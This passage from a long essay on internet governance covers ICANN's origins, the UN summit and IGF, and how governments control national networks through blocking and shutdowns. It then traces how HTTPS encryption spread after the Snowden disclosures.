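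In *anyone remember when the root servers were hi-jacked?*, Simon (2002) doubts that Postel was running a test. He published the original request, in which Postel wrote of a "small step" in a transition that would end with IANA editing the root itself. Postel did not mention a test or plans to switch back. Simon also has a taped interview in which Magaziner says that Postel suggested the word "test" to save face. Dave Crocker disagrees, and remembers Postel explaining weeks earlier that he needed a backup in case Network Solutions "would go rogue".

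Gilmore's recollection makes the two versions easier to reconcile. He worked on CORE and served with Postel on the Internet Society's board, so he was not neutral. He says Postel feared that Network Solutions would refuse to load CORE's seven domains. A backup in case the company refused was also a way to introduce competitors over its objections, and probably the government's. Simon therefore seems right that the purpose was political, even if Postel also had technical reasons.

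Postel told the *Los Angeles Times* that officials had asked how IANA could do this without their permission. "Well, IANA never asked them before about anything," he said. Neither side could point to a statute. Custom supported Postel and was enough to persuade several operators to follow him, but the government held the contracts, including the one that paid for his office.

### ICANN

Magaziner's first proposals met strong opposition, and in June 1998 the Commerce Department replaced them with a statement of policy, the White Paper. It called for a private non-profit corporation, based in the United States, with an international board that excluded government officials. Postel and his lawyer, Joe Sims, wrote the bylaws of such a corporation largely in private. They recruited board members who had taken no part in the earlier fights and so knew little about domain names. Postel was going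 to be the chief technical officer, but he died on 16 October 1998, just as they were setting up the corporation, which left the board without his knowledge or the trust he had built up.

Congress never passed a law creating ICANN. The Commerce Department gave ICANN control of the root by contract, could take that control back on 120 days' notice, and had to give written approval for every change to the root file. Network Solutions accepted ICANN's authority only under pressure from the department, and in return kept its monopoly over the .com registry for years.

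ICANN used access to the root to make rules. Anyone who registered a domain under .com, .org or .net had to let the registrar publish their name, telephone number and address. They also had to accept arbitration if a trademark owner complained, and the complainant chose the arbitration service from ICANN's approved list. These were decisions about privacy and property, although the Commerce Department described ICANN's work as technical coordination.

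The department had approved ICANN on the understanding that members would help elect its board. Milton Mueller, a Georgia Tech professor who took part in these disputes, described what followed to Hendrix (2025) in *What the History of Internet Governance Tells Us About the Future*. ICANN delayed the election by three years and cut the number of elected seats. When voters chose critics, including a member of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' group, the rest of the board kept them out of its decisions and later abolished the elections. Mueller had campaigned for elections but admits that the lawyers' wish to protect the corporation from disruption "wasn't entirely unreasonable".

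### The World Summit and the word "roles"

According to Mueller, ICANN was so chaotic in its early years that the US government decided it could not yet give up control of it. Other governments complained that the United States had created a body to govern a global resource and then kept all the power over it. They pressed the complaint at the UN's World Summit on the Information Society, which met in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005.

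The Internet Governance Project, the policy group that Mueller runs, says the summit began in hostility, with governments trying to regain power over communications from bodies they did not control. *Twenty Years On* (Payne and McDonald, 2026) credits the summit with bringing governments, companies and civil society together on the subject for the first time. Both accounts seem accurate. The summit neither gave the UN control, as some governments wanted, nor unconditionally endorsed the ICANN model that others defended.

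The compromise appears in the summit's final text, the Tunis Agenda, which defines internet governance as governments, the private sector and civil society developing and applying shared principles, norms, rules and procedures "in their respective roles". The UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025) repeats this definition. The Tunis Agenda gave governments the role of deciding international public policy. It also called for "enhanced cooperation" so that governments could perform that role on an equal footing, which meant without the United States having more power than the rest.

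This differs from multistakeholder governance as most engineers understood it, because governments decide matters of public policy. The definition also doesn't list the technical community as a separate group, so the people who had built and run the system had to count as business or civil society.

The formula works only if someone can separate public policy from the rest, which is hard to do in the root. When Palestinians wanted the domain .ps, they first persuaded the keepers of the standard country list to include the code. IANA then approved .ps as a routine matter. The technical work was trivial, but it gave a territory of disputed statehood the same kind of domain as any recognised country. Because Postel relied on the list, its keepers made the political decision instead of IANA.

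The Internet Governance Project argues that dividing the roles was never workable, and notes that a UN working group on enhanced cooperation met from 2016 to 2018 without achieving anything substantive. But this difficulty also supports the governments' case. If ICANN can't avoid making public policy when it adds a domain or settles a trademark dispute, one can reasonably ask why a private corporation should do so without governments, at least some of which answer to voters.

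The summit's main practical result was the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), an annual UN meeting open to all these groups. Afnic, the registry for .fr, notes that the forum has no formal decision-making power. Governments agreed to keep discussing who should control the root, which they had been unable to settle.

### The end of US oversight

The dispute resumed in December 2012, when the ITU held a conference in Dubai to revise its telecommunications treaty. Other governments again pointed out that the United States was promoting governance by all stakeholders while keeping a special power over ICANN. Eighty-nine states signed the revised treaty, but the United States and most European countries refused. Mueller says the experience helped convince the Obama administration that the best response was to give up this power, as the government had promised in 1998.

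Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about US surveillance increased the pressure. Mueller thinks it was "not entirely unfair" for other countries to link ICANN to the National Security Agency, although the agency had not used ICANN to spy on anyone. In March 2014 the Commerce Department announced that it would give up its role if ICANN could produce an acceptable plan. The following month Brazil hosted NETmundial, a conference on the transition and on surveillance, where governments, business and civil society took turns speaking at separate microphones. Mueller regards the conference as the high point of the multistakeholder idea.

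The United States made reform of ICANN a condition of giving up its oversight. Under the new bylaws, the groups that make up ICANN's community can together remove directors or the whole board. They can also reject budgets and changes to the bylaws, and the rulings of an independent review panel bind the board. The US government had been the only outside body able to overrule ICANN, and the reformers wanted ICANN's own participants to take over that role. Senator Ted Cruz and other opponents warned that the transfer would give Russia and China control of the internet and lead to censorship, but ICANN's contract with the US government expired on 1 October 2016.

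Ten years later, neither Russia nor China controls ICANN, and states that censor have done so on their own national networks, as they could before 2016. The norm against putting states in charge therefore recovered where a state had held the most direct power, though not quite in its original form. Postel had run the root with a few colleagues and a page or two of rules, while ICANN runs it with lawyers, committees and many contracts.

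### Whom the multistakeholder bodies serve

Critics have long said that such bodies serve companies, and ICANN's first structure gave them good reason. Seven constituencies elected members to the council that dealt with domain names. One firm could belong to as many as four of them, while individuals who owned domain names had no voting constituency. Mueller, who supports the model, concedes that it was naive to think more participation would make everything better. Participating takes time and money that few besides specialists and companies with a financial interest can spare.

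His reply is that state institutions suffer from the same imbalances and from monopoly power of their own. He has a point, but voters can remove some governments, and ICANN abolished the closest thing it had to a public vote. ICANN's defenders say that its legitimacy comes from consensus among the people affected and that elections would not provide it. Postel saw the difficulty with both positions in 1998, when he asked of the internet's roughly 60 million users, "who represents them?" Neither an election with a small turnout nor a consensus among people who can afford to attend answers that question.

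The charge that ICANN serves the United States was plainly true in one sense until 2016, because an American department had to approve each change. The charge has less force now, although ICANN is still a California corporation subject to American courts. Developing countries complain more persistently about who gets heard. Global Partners Digital's *WSIS+20* (2025) reports that members of the G77, the main group of developing countries at the UN, see a "governance deficit" in which governments and industry in richer countries increasingly make decisions that affect them. Taking part in ICANN requires money for travel and staff, and ending the US government's approval role did not change who could pay for them.

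### The 2025 review

The UN renewed the IGF's mandate in 2010 and 2015, according to CADE's *UN member states adopt WSIS+20 outcome document*, and each renewal gave governments a chance to end the forum. On 17 December 2025 the General Assembly made it permanent, with a secretariat in the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs, and asked the Secretary-General to propose sustainable funding. The next full review of the summit's results is due in 2035, according to IISD.

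Some G77 members and China had wanted a separate forum for governments only. The General Assembly instead called on the IGF to develop "a dialogue among Governments with the participation of all stakeholders". Global Partners Digital, a human rights group that followed the negotiations, thought that how the dialogue was implemented would determine whether it added anything to the IGF's existing track for parliamentarians.

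Rosas (2025), a director at the Internet Society, called the decision to make the IGF permanent "a significant victory" in *WSIS+20 Reaffirms Multistakeholder Governance and a Lasting IGF*, emphasising that the forum could now plan and raise money for the long term. The Internet Governance Project had also wanted a permanent IGF, but one independent of the UN, alongside ICANN. It described the result as the UN "swallowing" the forum, and asked whether the UN would become more open or internet governance would become more intergovernmental. It was less worried about the governmental dialogue, which it thought could work if governments brought their positions back to everyone else for discussion.

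The RCC, which brings together the communications authorities of several former Soviet states, gave a third interpretation, summarizing the resolution as support for consolidating a multilateral approach, meaning one led by governments. This is hard to reconcile with the resolution's statement that internet governance "must continue to be global and multi‑stakeholder in nature". But the same paragraph refers to each group's "respective roles and responsibilities", and the resolution revives the call for enhanced cooperation, so each side could find its own position in the text, as in 2005.

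Rosas is more persuasive about the immediate effect, since governments could have closed the forum and chose to keep it. The Internet Governance Project is concerned about later years, when having a UN secretariat and a UN budget may make it harder for the forum to go against governments' wishes. The General Assembly praised multistakeholder governance in general, but it did not recognize the 2016 transition, in which such governance replaced a government's authority, or the part that companies and engineers already play in making policy for names and addresses.

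The United States, Russia and Iran dissociated themselves from parts of the text on the day it was adopted. Payne and McDonald found it notable that the Americans and Russians so often objected to similar paragraphs, because the two had been far apart in earlier disputes. By 9 January 2026 the United States had also announced its withdrawal from 66 international organisations, including the UN department that hosts the IGF's secretariat. Payne and McDonald expected this to affect funding. It also meant that the government most identified with multistakeholder governance no longer supported the forum's host department.

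In July, CircleID's *Shaping the Future of the IGF* argued that the forum now had to show it was relevant because its place was secure. The forum will hold its first annual meeting since becoming permanent in Nairobi and online from 14 to 18 December 2026 (APC, 2026). ICANN's plans for the meeting include discussions of multilingual access, participation after the UN review, and new top-level domains, according to CircleID's *ICANN Outlines Internet Governance Agenda for IGF 2026*.

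## How governments regained control over national networks

Governments argued over the root for eighteen years, but most of their power over the internet now comes from the cables, access providers and companies on their own territory. PEN America's *Splintered Speech* describes the common view in the 1990s that the internet was too decentralised and too big for a repressive government to control fully or for long.

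### The ungovernable network

In February 1996 John Perry Barlow, a co-founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, wrote *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace*, in which he told the governments of the industrial world, "You have no sovereignty where we gather" (Boing Boing, 2016). In his covering email, *A Cyberspace Independence Declaration* (Barlow, 1996), he said he was angry about a new US law that punished indecent language online. He called users' virtual selves "immune to your sovereignty" in the declaration but conceded that governments would go on ruling their bodies. This was a large concession, because governments could also reach the cables and the staff of internet companies. The US Supreme Court struck down the ban on indecent material the following year, so Barlow got much of what he wanted from a national court.

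In *Law And Borders*, the lawyers Johnson and Post (1996) argued that border controls were "likely to prove futile" in any country that wanted to take part in global commerce. They reasoned that an internet address has no necessary connection to a place, that too much traffic crosses borders for officials to check, and that a determined user can appear to be somewhere else. They thought a government that wanted to keep out particular material would have to ban the internet or impose its law on the whole world. They also doubted that such control would be legitimate. If Minnesota could regulate a foreign gambling site because its residents could open it, then Singapore or Iraq could regulate American sites too, and every site would be subject to every country's law. They wanted states to defer to the rules users made for themselves, much as states defer to churches and clubs.

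Jack Goldsmith and Tim Wu argue in *Who Controls the Internet?* (2006) that governments keep control by coercing local intermediaries, according to Movius's (2007) summary. A state can put pressure on the access provider, search engine, bank or subsidiary that connects a foreign publisher with local readers, because that intermediary has employees, property and often a licence to lose. The state therefore doesn't have to reach the publisher or intercept every packet. Another review, *The Middle Lane on the Information Superhighway*, quotes Goldsmith and Wu's description of the result as "a bordered network".

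In 2000 a French court ordered Yahoo to stop French users from reaching auctions of Nazi memorabilia, and Yahoo replied that it could not tell where its users were. The court consulted three experts, including Vint Cerf. They estimated that Yahoo could identify about 70% of French users from their IP addresses, and perhaps 90% if it also asked users their nationality. Yahoo had assets in France, and in January 2001 it removed the items from its auctions everywhere.

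Johnson and Post were therefore wrong about addresses, which turned out to reveal a user's location well enough for most purposes. They were right that determined users could disguise their location, as people do today with virtual private networks (VPNs), which relay traffic through a computer elsewhere. Their worry about overlapping laws also still applies, since a French ruling led Yahoo to change its service for Americans.

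### Where a state can intervene

Each method of control needs a chokepoint, a service or link that many others depend on, so that whoever controls it can monitor, exclude or charge them.

In the simplest blocking method, the government gives access providers a list of IP addresses, and the providers' routers discard packets sent to those addresses. This can block unrelated sites, which often share an address, and a service can evade the block by moving to a new address in minutes. When Russia's communications regulator, Roskomnadzor, tried to block the messaging app Telegram in April 2018, Telegram kept switching addresses within Amazon's and Google's clouds. The regulator blocked more than 15 million of those companies' addresses, which disrupted shops and other businesses. Telegram mostly kept working, and Roskomnadzor gave up the block in 2020.

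To block a site by name, an internet provider's resolver returns a false address, or none, for a listed domain. This blocks every page under the domain, but users can avoid it by choosing another resolver. China counters this by inserting false answers into DNS traffic as it passes, which can also affect people abroad. In March 2010, some users in Chile and the United States received false addresses for Facebook and YouTube because their queries had gone to a copy of a root server in Beijing.

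A government can also inspect traffic at the international gateways, where a country's networks connect with foreign ones. Middleboxes there scan for a forbidden site's name or a recognisable pattern, then drop the connection, slow it down or forge an instruction to end it, as Comcast did with BitTorrent. Matching errors can disrupt many unrelated sites. In March 2021 Russia slowed connections to any name containing "t.co", Twitter's domain for short links, which also slowed microsoft.com and reddit.com. If the equipment handles a protocol badly, the operator may block that protocol entirely. *Insights into an Iranian Internet Shutdown* found that Iran began blocking QUIC, a newer transport protocol, before its June 2025 shutdown and was still blocking it afterwards.

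Inspecting internet traffic works best when it enters and leaves a country through few gateways. In July 2025 Kyrgyzstan nationalised a telecommunications company, ElKat, and ordered all other providers to send their international traffic through it. *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (Vesteinsson, 2026), the annual survey by the US group Freedom House, reports that the authorities called this monopoly temporary but proposed extending it when the first year ended.

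Governments can order platforms and app stores to remove content without installing any equipment. In September 2021, Apple and Google removed an app made by supporters of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny after officials threatened to prosecute the companies' local staff. Most phones get their apps from one of those two companies, so officials had to pressure only two. Such orders can easily lead companies to remove lawful speech, because refusing is riskier for them than complying. According to The Wire, agencies and police in India send takedown orders directly to companies through a website that X, which has challenged the system, calls a "censorship portal".

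Data localisation laws require companies to keep data about a country's residents on servers in that country. The servers then become a chokepoint, because police can enter the building that houses them and question the company that runs them. Russia blocked LinkedIn in 2016 for failing to comply, and in 2018 Apple moved its Chinese customers' cloud storage to a company owned by a provincial government. Localisation costs small foreign services proportionally more than large ones, and it makes the data easier for local thieves and officials to reach.

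In a shutdown, the government orders operators to stop carrying all traffic. This also cuts off uses of the network that the government wasn't targeting, including payments, maps and calls for help.

### China, Russia and Iran

China's government moved to control the country's international internet connections before most Chinese people had heard of the internet. On 1 February 1996, a week before Barlow's declaration, the State Council ordered that they all go through gateways run by the telecommunications ministry. The government added filters as the network grew, and by 2009 it was blocking Facebook and Twitter. Google moved its Chinese search service to Hong Kong in 2010 because it no longer wanted to censor results.

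China nevertheless became the world's largest exporter, which is hard to reconcile with Johnson and Post's proviso about global commerce. *Damocles's Switchboard* offers a partial explanation. Information carries political ideas, but it is also raw material for companies that use data. When a government blocks foreign services to keep out the ideas, it leaves the data to domestic companies, which benefit if the economy is large and most people are online. A small country could not expect to gain as much.

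Russia had to add controls to a network that already had many providers and foreign links. Its "sovereign internet" law, which took effect in November 2019, made providers install inspection equipment that Roskomnadzor operates remotely. The law also provided for a national version of the domain name system. Its official purpose was to keep the Russian network running if foreigners cut it off.

Russia's restrictions became much harsher in 2025. Authorities began shutting down mobile internet, often citing drone threats, and in September created a list of "socially significant" services that operators should keep available during shutdowns. Vesteinsson reports that the list included state media, the social network VK and the state-backed messaging app Max. In November officials cut mobile internet in parts of Ulyanovsk region and said the cuts would last until the war in Ukraine ended. A February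 2026 law lets the Federal Security Service order shutdowns once the president issues a decree. Moscow had a 19-day mobile internet shutdown that March, and during the Victory Day holiday in May, people could not open some of the listed services either.

Russians have adapted to some of the state's internet controls. The Straits Times' *Two phones and an app* (2026) describes a designer in Moscow who turned on a VPN to use WhatsApp, which Russia blocks, and turned it off to buy a ticket from Russian Railways, whose site rejects VPN users. She carried a second phone for other messages. Officials present the push towards Russian apps as "digital sovereignty", meaning a state's control of the networks, data and services within its territory. The Irish Times' *‘Nothing works’* (2026) reports that people had gone back to cash and paper maps, and that pro-war reporters and regional governors, who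 rarely criticise the state, had complained.

The shutdowns continued despite the complaints. *Map shows scale of Russia's growing internet crackdown* (Pedler, 2026) reports that Amnezia, a VPN provider, counted 80 disruptions in 36 regions between 15 September and 20 October. Amnezia has an interest in the subject, since it sells a way around the restrictions. It also reported that several operators or regions had begun losing service at once, which it took as a sign of central control. Wired connections often kept working.

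Iran has gone furthest. During its war with Israel in June 2025, the government cut nearly all international internet traffic, then began restoring selected services within a day. On 8 January 2026, during mass protests, it imposed a shutdown that lasted about 20 days. Security forces killed thousands of people in the crackdown. The January shutdown was crude. It disrupted even the National Information Network, the domestic system Iran had built to work without foreign connections, according to *From War to Sovereignty* (2026) by IODA, a research project that measures internet outages.

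Iran's next shutdown began on 28 February, when the United States and Israel attacked, and lasted about 88 days. This time the domestic network kept running, and a growing list of people and companies had access to the global internet. *Iran’s Internet Blackout* (Madory, 2026) reports that an Iranian spokesperson said in March that access was for those who could "carry the voice of the government further". Madory, an analyst at the network measurement company Kentik, thinks this selective access undermines the official security argument, since officials and soldiers were more likely targets for foreign hackers than the 90 million people without access. In April the government introduced "Internet Pro". By May it cost five times the normal price and required subscribers to accept surveillance.

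IODA cites an estimate that the shutdown cost Iran's economy about $40 million a day. Johnson and Post had said that a state could cut itself off only by giving up trade, and Iran's government tried to limit that loss by reconnecting the businesses it needed most. Service began returning on 26 May. Some monitors put network capacity at 86% of its earlier level, but actual international traffic was at about 60% two days later, according to Kentik data cited in Filterwatch's *Network Monitoring May 2026* (2026). Filterwatch's *Network Monitoring June 2026* (2026) found the recovery still incomplete. Lawmakers have since received a bill to tighten censorship further, according to RFE/RL's *Iran Moves To Tighten Grip On The Internet With New Bill*.

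Russia and Iran have both moved from lists of forbidden services towards lists of permitted ones. Under a list of forbidden services, a new application works until an official notices it, but under a list of permitted ones, its maker has to get approval before anyone can use it. The end-to-end norm had made such approval unnecessary. Approved services also remain under supervision. Meduza's *Russia’s Digital Development Ministry tries to crack down on banned sites* (2026) reports that in August the ministry began acting against permitted sites that carried banned content, including advertisements for VPNs.

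### Counting shutdowns

*Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance* (Rosson and Anthonio, 2026) counted at least 313 internet shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, up from 304 the year before. Myanmar had 95, India 65, Russia 19, Iran 11 and China only two. Armed conflict accounted for 125 of them and protests for 64.

The count comes from Access Now, a digital rights group, and a coalition of more than 366 organisations. They combine traffic measurements with news reports, government orders and witnesses' accounts. They count a disruption only if it is deliberate, lasts more than an hour and has an identifiable cause. The count includes deliberate slowing of internet connections and the blocking of messaging or social platforms, but not the blocking of news sites, which Access Now treats as censorship.

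Access Now's *KeepItOn data methodology* counts roughly one shutdown per decision by someone in authority. If a government plans a season of exam-day shutdowns in advance, they count as one entry, but repeated snap decisions during protests count as many. Duration doesn't matter, so an 88-day national blackout counts the same as a two-hour shutdown in one town. This counting method is also why Amnezia could record more disruptions in five weeks than Access Now recorded for Russia in a year. China's figure is low because constant filtering makes shutdowns less necessary and because reporting them from inside the country is dangerous. India's is high partly because courts there require officials to publish their orders.

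The increase from 304 to 313 is small enough that better reporting could explain it, so a longer comparison is more informative. The Wire's *India, Asia-Pacific and the Surge of Internet Shutdowns in 2025* notes that the number of countries with shutdowns grew from 28 in 2016 to 52, though monitoring also improved over those years. How countries rank depends on the measure. In Internet Society's *Shutdown Trends from 2019 to 2025* (2026), India has by far the most shutdowns, but China has spent the most days under one.

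The UN Human Rights Council condemned deliberate disruptions of internet access in 2016, so there is at least a declared norm against them. Governments publicly acknowledged shutdowns in only a third of the protest cases, which suggests that many still want to hide them. But Algeria, India, Iraq and Syria openly cut connections to stop cheating in exams, and by Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's test, such routine, unembarrassed use is a sign that the norm is eroding.

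Some governments have faced consequences for breaking the norm. Nepal banned 26 platforms on 4 September 2025 for failing to register, and mass protests followed. The government lifted the ban four days later, after police had killed protesters, and the prime minister resigned. A West African regional court ruled in 2025 that a shutdown in Senegal had been unlawful. In Bangladesh, lawmakers proposed banning shutdowns after Sheikh Hasina's government fell, and the country had the largest improvement in Freedom House's survey for the second year running.

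### Sovereignty in democracies

Democratic governments also apply national law to the internet. The European Union's data protection regulation, in force since 2018, covers foreign companies that serve people in Europe. The EU's Digital Services Act makes large platforms assess and reduce certain risks. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million under the act. American officials called this censorship and barred a former EU commissioner from the United States.

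The legitimacy argument for government control is that somebody will make the rules anyway. If European legislatures don't decide how a platform may use personal data, the platform's managers or the law of its home country will, and European voters can't remove those managers or change that law. According to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, global connectivity caused resentment in democracies as well as dictatorships, because an American invention carrying American ideas about speech challenged local political control. Johnson and Post had wanted the people most involved in a network to govern it, which was easier to defend when those people were a small minority who had chosen to join.

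The other argument concerns foreign control. Synergy Research Group estimated in 2025 that Amazon, Microsoft and Google had about 70% of Europe's cloud market and European companies had 15%. A 2018 US law can require American providers to hand over data they control, even if it is stored abroad. A Microsoft executive told the French Senate in June 2025 that he could not guarantee this would never happen to French data. A month earlier, the Associated Press had reported that the International Criminal Court's chief prosecutor lost his Microsoft email after the United States sanctioned him. Microsoft denied cutting off services to the court, which later decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source product.

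European governments want more local providers for these reasons. This resembles one of six strategies in *Infrastructural power* (Ortiz Freuler, 2025), which is to create smaller local nodes to reduce dependence on a point that someone else controls. Local providers may cost more and offer fewer services. American companies now sell "sovereign" clouds with European staff, but the parent companies remain under US law. Buying locally would still reduce a real dependence on foreign providers, and it doesn't stop Europeans from using foreign services.

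Other measures by democracies are closer to the methods described above. In March 2022 the EU banned the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik, and access providers blocked their sites. An EU court upheld the ban. Australia has barred under-16s from major social platforms since December 2025. Companies had deleted about 5 million accounts by the following March, but in one early survey 85% of children under 16 said they still used such platforms. Vesteinsson warns that age checks collect face scans and identity documents, and that repressive governments can copy the idea. Turkey's parliament passed a bill that would run the checks through a government identity system, linking every account to a real name.

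Courts can limit government control in some places. They have paused most state age-check laws for social media in the US, and a European company can challenge a fine. Iranians had no comparable way to challenge the loss of their internet connection.

### Huawei's New IP

States could in principle have changed the protocols themselves. In September 2019 Huawei, with two Chinese telecommunications operators and China's industry ministry, proposed that the ITU begin work on a "New IP". They argued that best-effort delivery could not support holographic calls, remote surgery or automated factories, which need guaranteed timing. Their design would also have allowed addresses of different lengths, joined several kinds of network and built security into the network layer.

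People worried about the choice of the ITU as much as the design, because it would have given work on IP to a body of states instead of the IETF. The *Financial Times* reported in March 2020 that the design might let a central point in the network cut off an individual address. Huawei said the work was purely technical. The IETF told the ITU that it saw no evidence that existing protocols could not evolve to meet the stated needs, and that a parallel effort would risk creating networks that couldn't work together. European governments and Europe's internet address registry also objected. The ITU did not adopt the proposal, though Huawei continued to promote some of the ideas under other names.

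Adoption by the ITU would not have been enough for New IP to replace IP. ITU standards are voluntary, and even IPv6, with the IETF's full support, has not displaced IPv4. The governments with the strictest controls also had little need for New IP, because China, Russia and Iran filter traffic on networks that run ordinary TCP/IP.

### One network with different rules

"Fragmentation" has several meanings. *Internet Fragmentation* (Drake, Cerf and Kleinwächter, 2016) distinguishes technical fragmentation, in which systems can no longer exchange packets reliably, from fragmentation caused by government policy or companies' business decisions. Vesteinsson uses the word for governments' efforts to isolate their populations. Simmons and Hulvey (2023) describe how states build "cyberborders" from laws, practices and network architecture, so that online boundaries come to follow territorial ones.

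A technical split would mean incompatible protocols, or two networks that gave the same address or name to different places. Most of the evidence from Iran suggests that no such split occurred. Networks announce to each other which addresses they can reach. In the January shutdown, Iran's announcements stayed in the global routing table while equipment inside the country discarded the traffic. IPinfo (2026) found that only 0.5% of the previously reachable addresses still responded. Cloudflare (2026) saw the same pattern for IPv4 in both shutdowns and concluded that Iran was probably filtering traffic or admitting only approved connections. But nearly all of Iran's IPv6 announcements disappeared in January and had not returned by late May.

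Iran's domestic network and Russia's national domain name system (DNS) would make it easier to split the internet into separate networks. North Korea already keeps most of its people on a separate internal network. If Russia's DNS began giving different answers from the global root, it would create the naming conflict that the Internet Architecture Board warned about in 2000. So far, though, the main divisions come from different national rules on a network that still shares its protocols, addresses and root.

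The distinction made no difference to someone in Tehran in March, but it mattered when the government changed its mind. On 26 May, traffic from Iran rose within hours to about fifteen times the previous week's level, without anyone first having to replace a protocol or negotiate a common set of addresses.

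## How encryption restored part of the end-to-end design

The spread of encryption is the clearest case of a founding norm regaining strength. Comcast could single out BitTorrent uploads, and Iran's filters can look for a forbidden name, because equipment inside a network can read at least part of the traffic it carries. Encryption between the endpoints removes much of that ability. In 2015, fewer than half of the pages opened in Google Chrome came over an encrypted connection, and nearly all do now.

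In 1984, Saltzer, Reed and Clark gave encryption as an example of a job for the endpoints. If the network does the encrypting, users have to trust it with their keys, and the data is readable again before it reaches the application. The application must still check that a message is genuine.

### A network built for colleagues

The internet's designers nevertheless left encryption out of the basic protocols. They were connecting colleagues, and until recently cryptography had been mainly a government activity. Vermeer writes that before the 1970s the Defense Department made and used encryption products and hardly anyone else had a use for them.

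The Morris worm of November 1988 disabled about a tenth of the computers then on the internet, by an estimate that Bucknall and colleagues cite. It spread by exploiting flaws in mail and directory software, guessing passwords, and using machines' settings that let in another machine's users without a password. Encrypting the traffic would not have stopped it. The worm exposed the danger of relying on trust among colleagues, yet Cornell University's inquiry argued that scholars "should not have to build walls as high as the sky".

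Around the same time, Steve Bellovin, a researcher at Bell Labs, described weaknesses in the protocols themselves. Because TCP/IP did not verify source addresses, an attacker who could predict a target computer's sequence numbers could pose as a machine the target trusted and run commands on the target.

### How two strangers agree on a secret

A browser and a server that have never communicated must first agree on a key, over a connection that anyone along the path may be reading. Suppose both use the public numbers 17 and 3. The browser picks a secret number, 6, raises 3 to that power, divides by 17 and sends the remainder, which is 15. The server picks 7, does the same calculation and sends its remainder, 11. The browser then raises 11 to the power 6, and the server raises 15 to the power 7. Each divides by 17 and gets a remainder of 8, which is their key.

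An eavesdropper has seen 17, 3, 15 and 11, but neither secret. Trial and error would find the secrets when the numbers are this small, but nobody has published a practical way to find them on ordinary computers when the numbers are hundreds of digits long. Most sites now use a variant based on elliptic curves, which works with shorter numbers.

The key exchange alone doesn't show the browser who is at the other end. A middlebox could agree on one key with the browser and another with the server, and read everything in between. The server therefore sends a certificate containing the site's name and public key, signed by a certificate authority (CA). *Why your CA is about to have a busy December* (Hurst, 2026) explains that the browser follows a chain of signatures from that certificate up to a root certificate that came with the browser. The server also signs its part of the key exchange.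 From then on, each side encrypts what it sends and adds a short code computed with the shared key, so the other side can reject anything altered on the way.

With encryption, an access provider can no longer read a web page or insert an advertisement into it. The provider can still see which server a customer contacts, when, and how much data moves. The browser usually also sends the site's name unencrypted at the start of the connection, and state filters check it.

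The list of trusted roots gives browser makers considerable power. In 2019 Kazakhstan told residents to install a government root certificate, which would have let it decrypt their web traffic. Google, Mozilla and Apple made their browsers reject it.

### From card payments to the whole web

Netscape designed the first version of this system, SSL, in the mid-1990s, mainly for the web. The IETF renamed it Transport Layer Security (TLS) and published it in 1999, and a standard for HTTPS, which is HTTP over TLS, followed in 2000. For years, sites used it mostly for payments, where the card industry required it. Bucknall and colleagues attribute the slow adoption elsewhere to cost and inconvenience. A site had to buy a certificate and complete a difficult installation, and if it didn't, its readers bore most of the risk.

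In June 2013 newspapers began publishing documents that Edward Snowden had taken from the US National Security Agency (NSA). They described mass surveillance, including the tapping of links between data centres within Google's and Yahoo's own networks, which carried users' data unencrypted. The IETF discussed the disclosures at its Vancouver meeting that November and published RFC 7258, *Pervasive Monitoring Is an Attack* (Farrell and Tschofenig, 2014), in May 2014.

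"Pervasive Monitoring Is an Attack" (RFC 7258) defines an attack as conduct that defeats the intentions of the people communicating, without their agreement, whatever the motive. A spy agency, an advertising company and a criminal can use the same techniques, and a protocol cannot distinguish them, so a design that allowed benevolent monitoring would allow the other kinds too. Anyone writing a standard should therefore have a good answer if asked how it deals with mass monitoring.

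In the RFC, Farrell and Tschofenig aimed to make monitoring more expensive and easier to detect, and said that some revealing information would always leak. This was a more modest aim than The Register's headline suggested: *IETF plans to NSA-proof all future internet protocols* (2014). Farrell and Tschofenig accepted that operators need to watch traffic to manage networks and filter spam, and wrote that making networks unmanageable was "not an acceptable outcome". They also conceded that the IETF does not control what anyone deploys.

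The engineers had publicly said that a norm had been breached, which by Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's test is evidence that the norm still had force. They had done something similar with third-party cookies in 1997, but the browser makers had ignored them. This time, three practical changes followed.

Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority, opened to the public in December 2015. Its software proves that a server controls a domain, for example by placing a particular file on the site, then fetches a free certificate and renews it automatically. The US government required all federal websites to support HTTPS by the end of 2016. Browsers also began to warn about sites without HTTPS. Chrome labelled some unencrypted pages "Not secure" in 2017 and all of them in 2018.

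*HTTPS by default*, by Thompson, Acer and colleagues (2025), reports that between 30% and 45% of page loads in Chrome used HTTPS in 2015, depending on the platform. Threatpost's *Half of Chrome pageloads are HTTPS* reported that Mozilla and Google both passed the halfway mark in autumn 2016, and partly credited free certificates. A year later, Neowin's *More Chrome traffic is encrypted than ever before* reported that the share on Android phones had risen from 42% to 64%, and that the number of top 100 sites using HTTPS by default had risen from 37 to 71. By about 2020 the range across platforms in Chrome was 95% to 99%, and it has changed little since.

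These figures are based on pages opened, so they give more weight to big sites. Bucknall and colleagues cite a finding that half of the most popular websites still used plain HTTP by default in 2017, and that most smaller ones didn't support HTTPS at all.

Much of the remaining unencrypted traffic goes to private addresses, such as the settings page of a home router. No certificate authority can vouch for these addresses, because the same address exists in millions of homes. Excluding private sites, Thompson and colleagues put the encrypted share in 2025 at nearly 97% on Linux, 98% on Windows and over 99% on Android and Mac. In October 2026 Chrome began asking all users for permission before opening an unencrypted connection to a public site. *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026) explains that the old label appeared only after the user's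 data had been exposed.

Google had commercial reasons to push for encryption, which keeps access providers, but not Google, from reading what people do on Google's services. Blocking third-party cookies would have cost Google advertising revenue, and it kept allowing them by default. The engineers' norm recovered where it matched the interests of the companies that controlled the endpoints.

### Repairs that took longer

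Bucknall and colleagues compare HTTPS with three other repairs for which the technology has also existed for years. IPv6, a standard since 1998, serves about half of internet users by Google's count, while APNIC estimates 40%. DNSSEC, which signs DNS answers, dates from 2005, and its adoption is still in single-digit percentages. RPKI, which protects routes, has only recently reached about 50% coverage.

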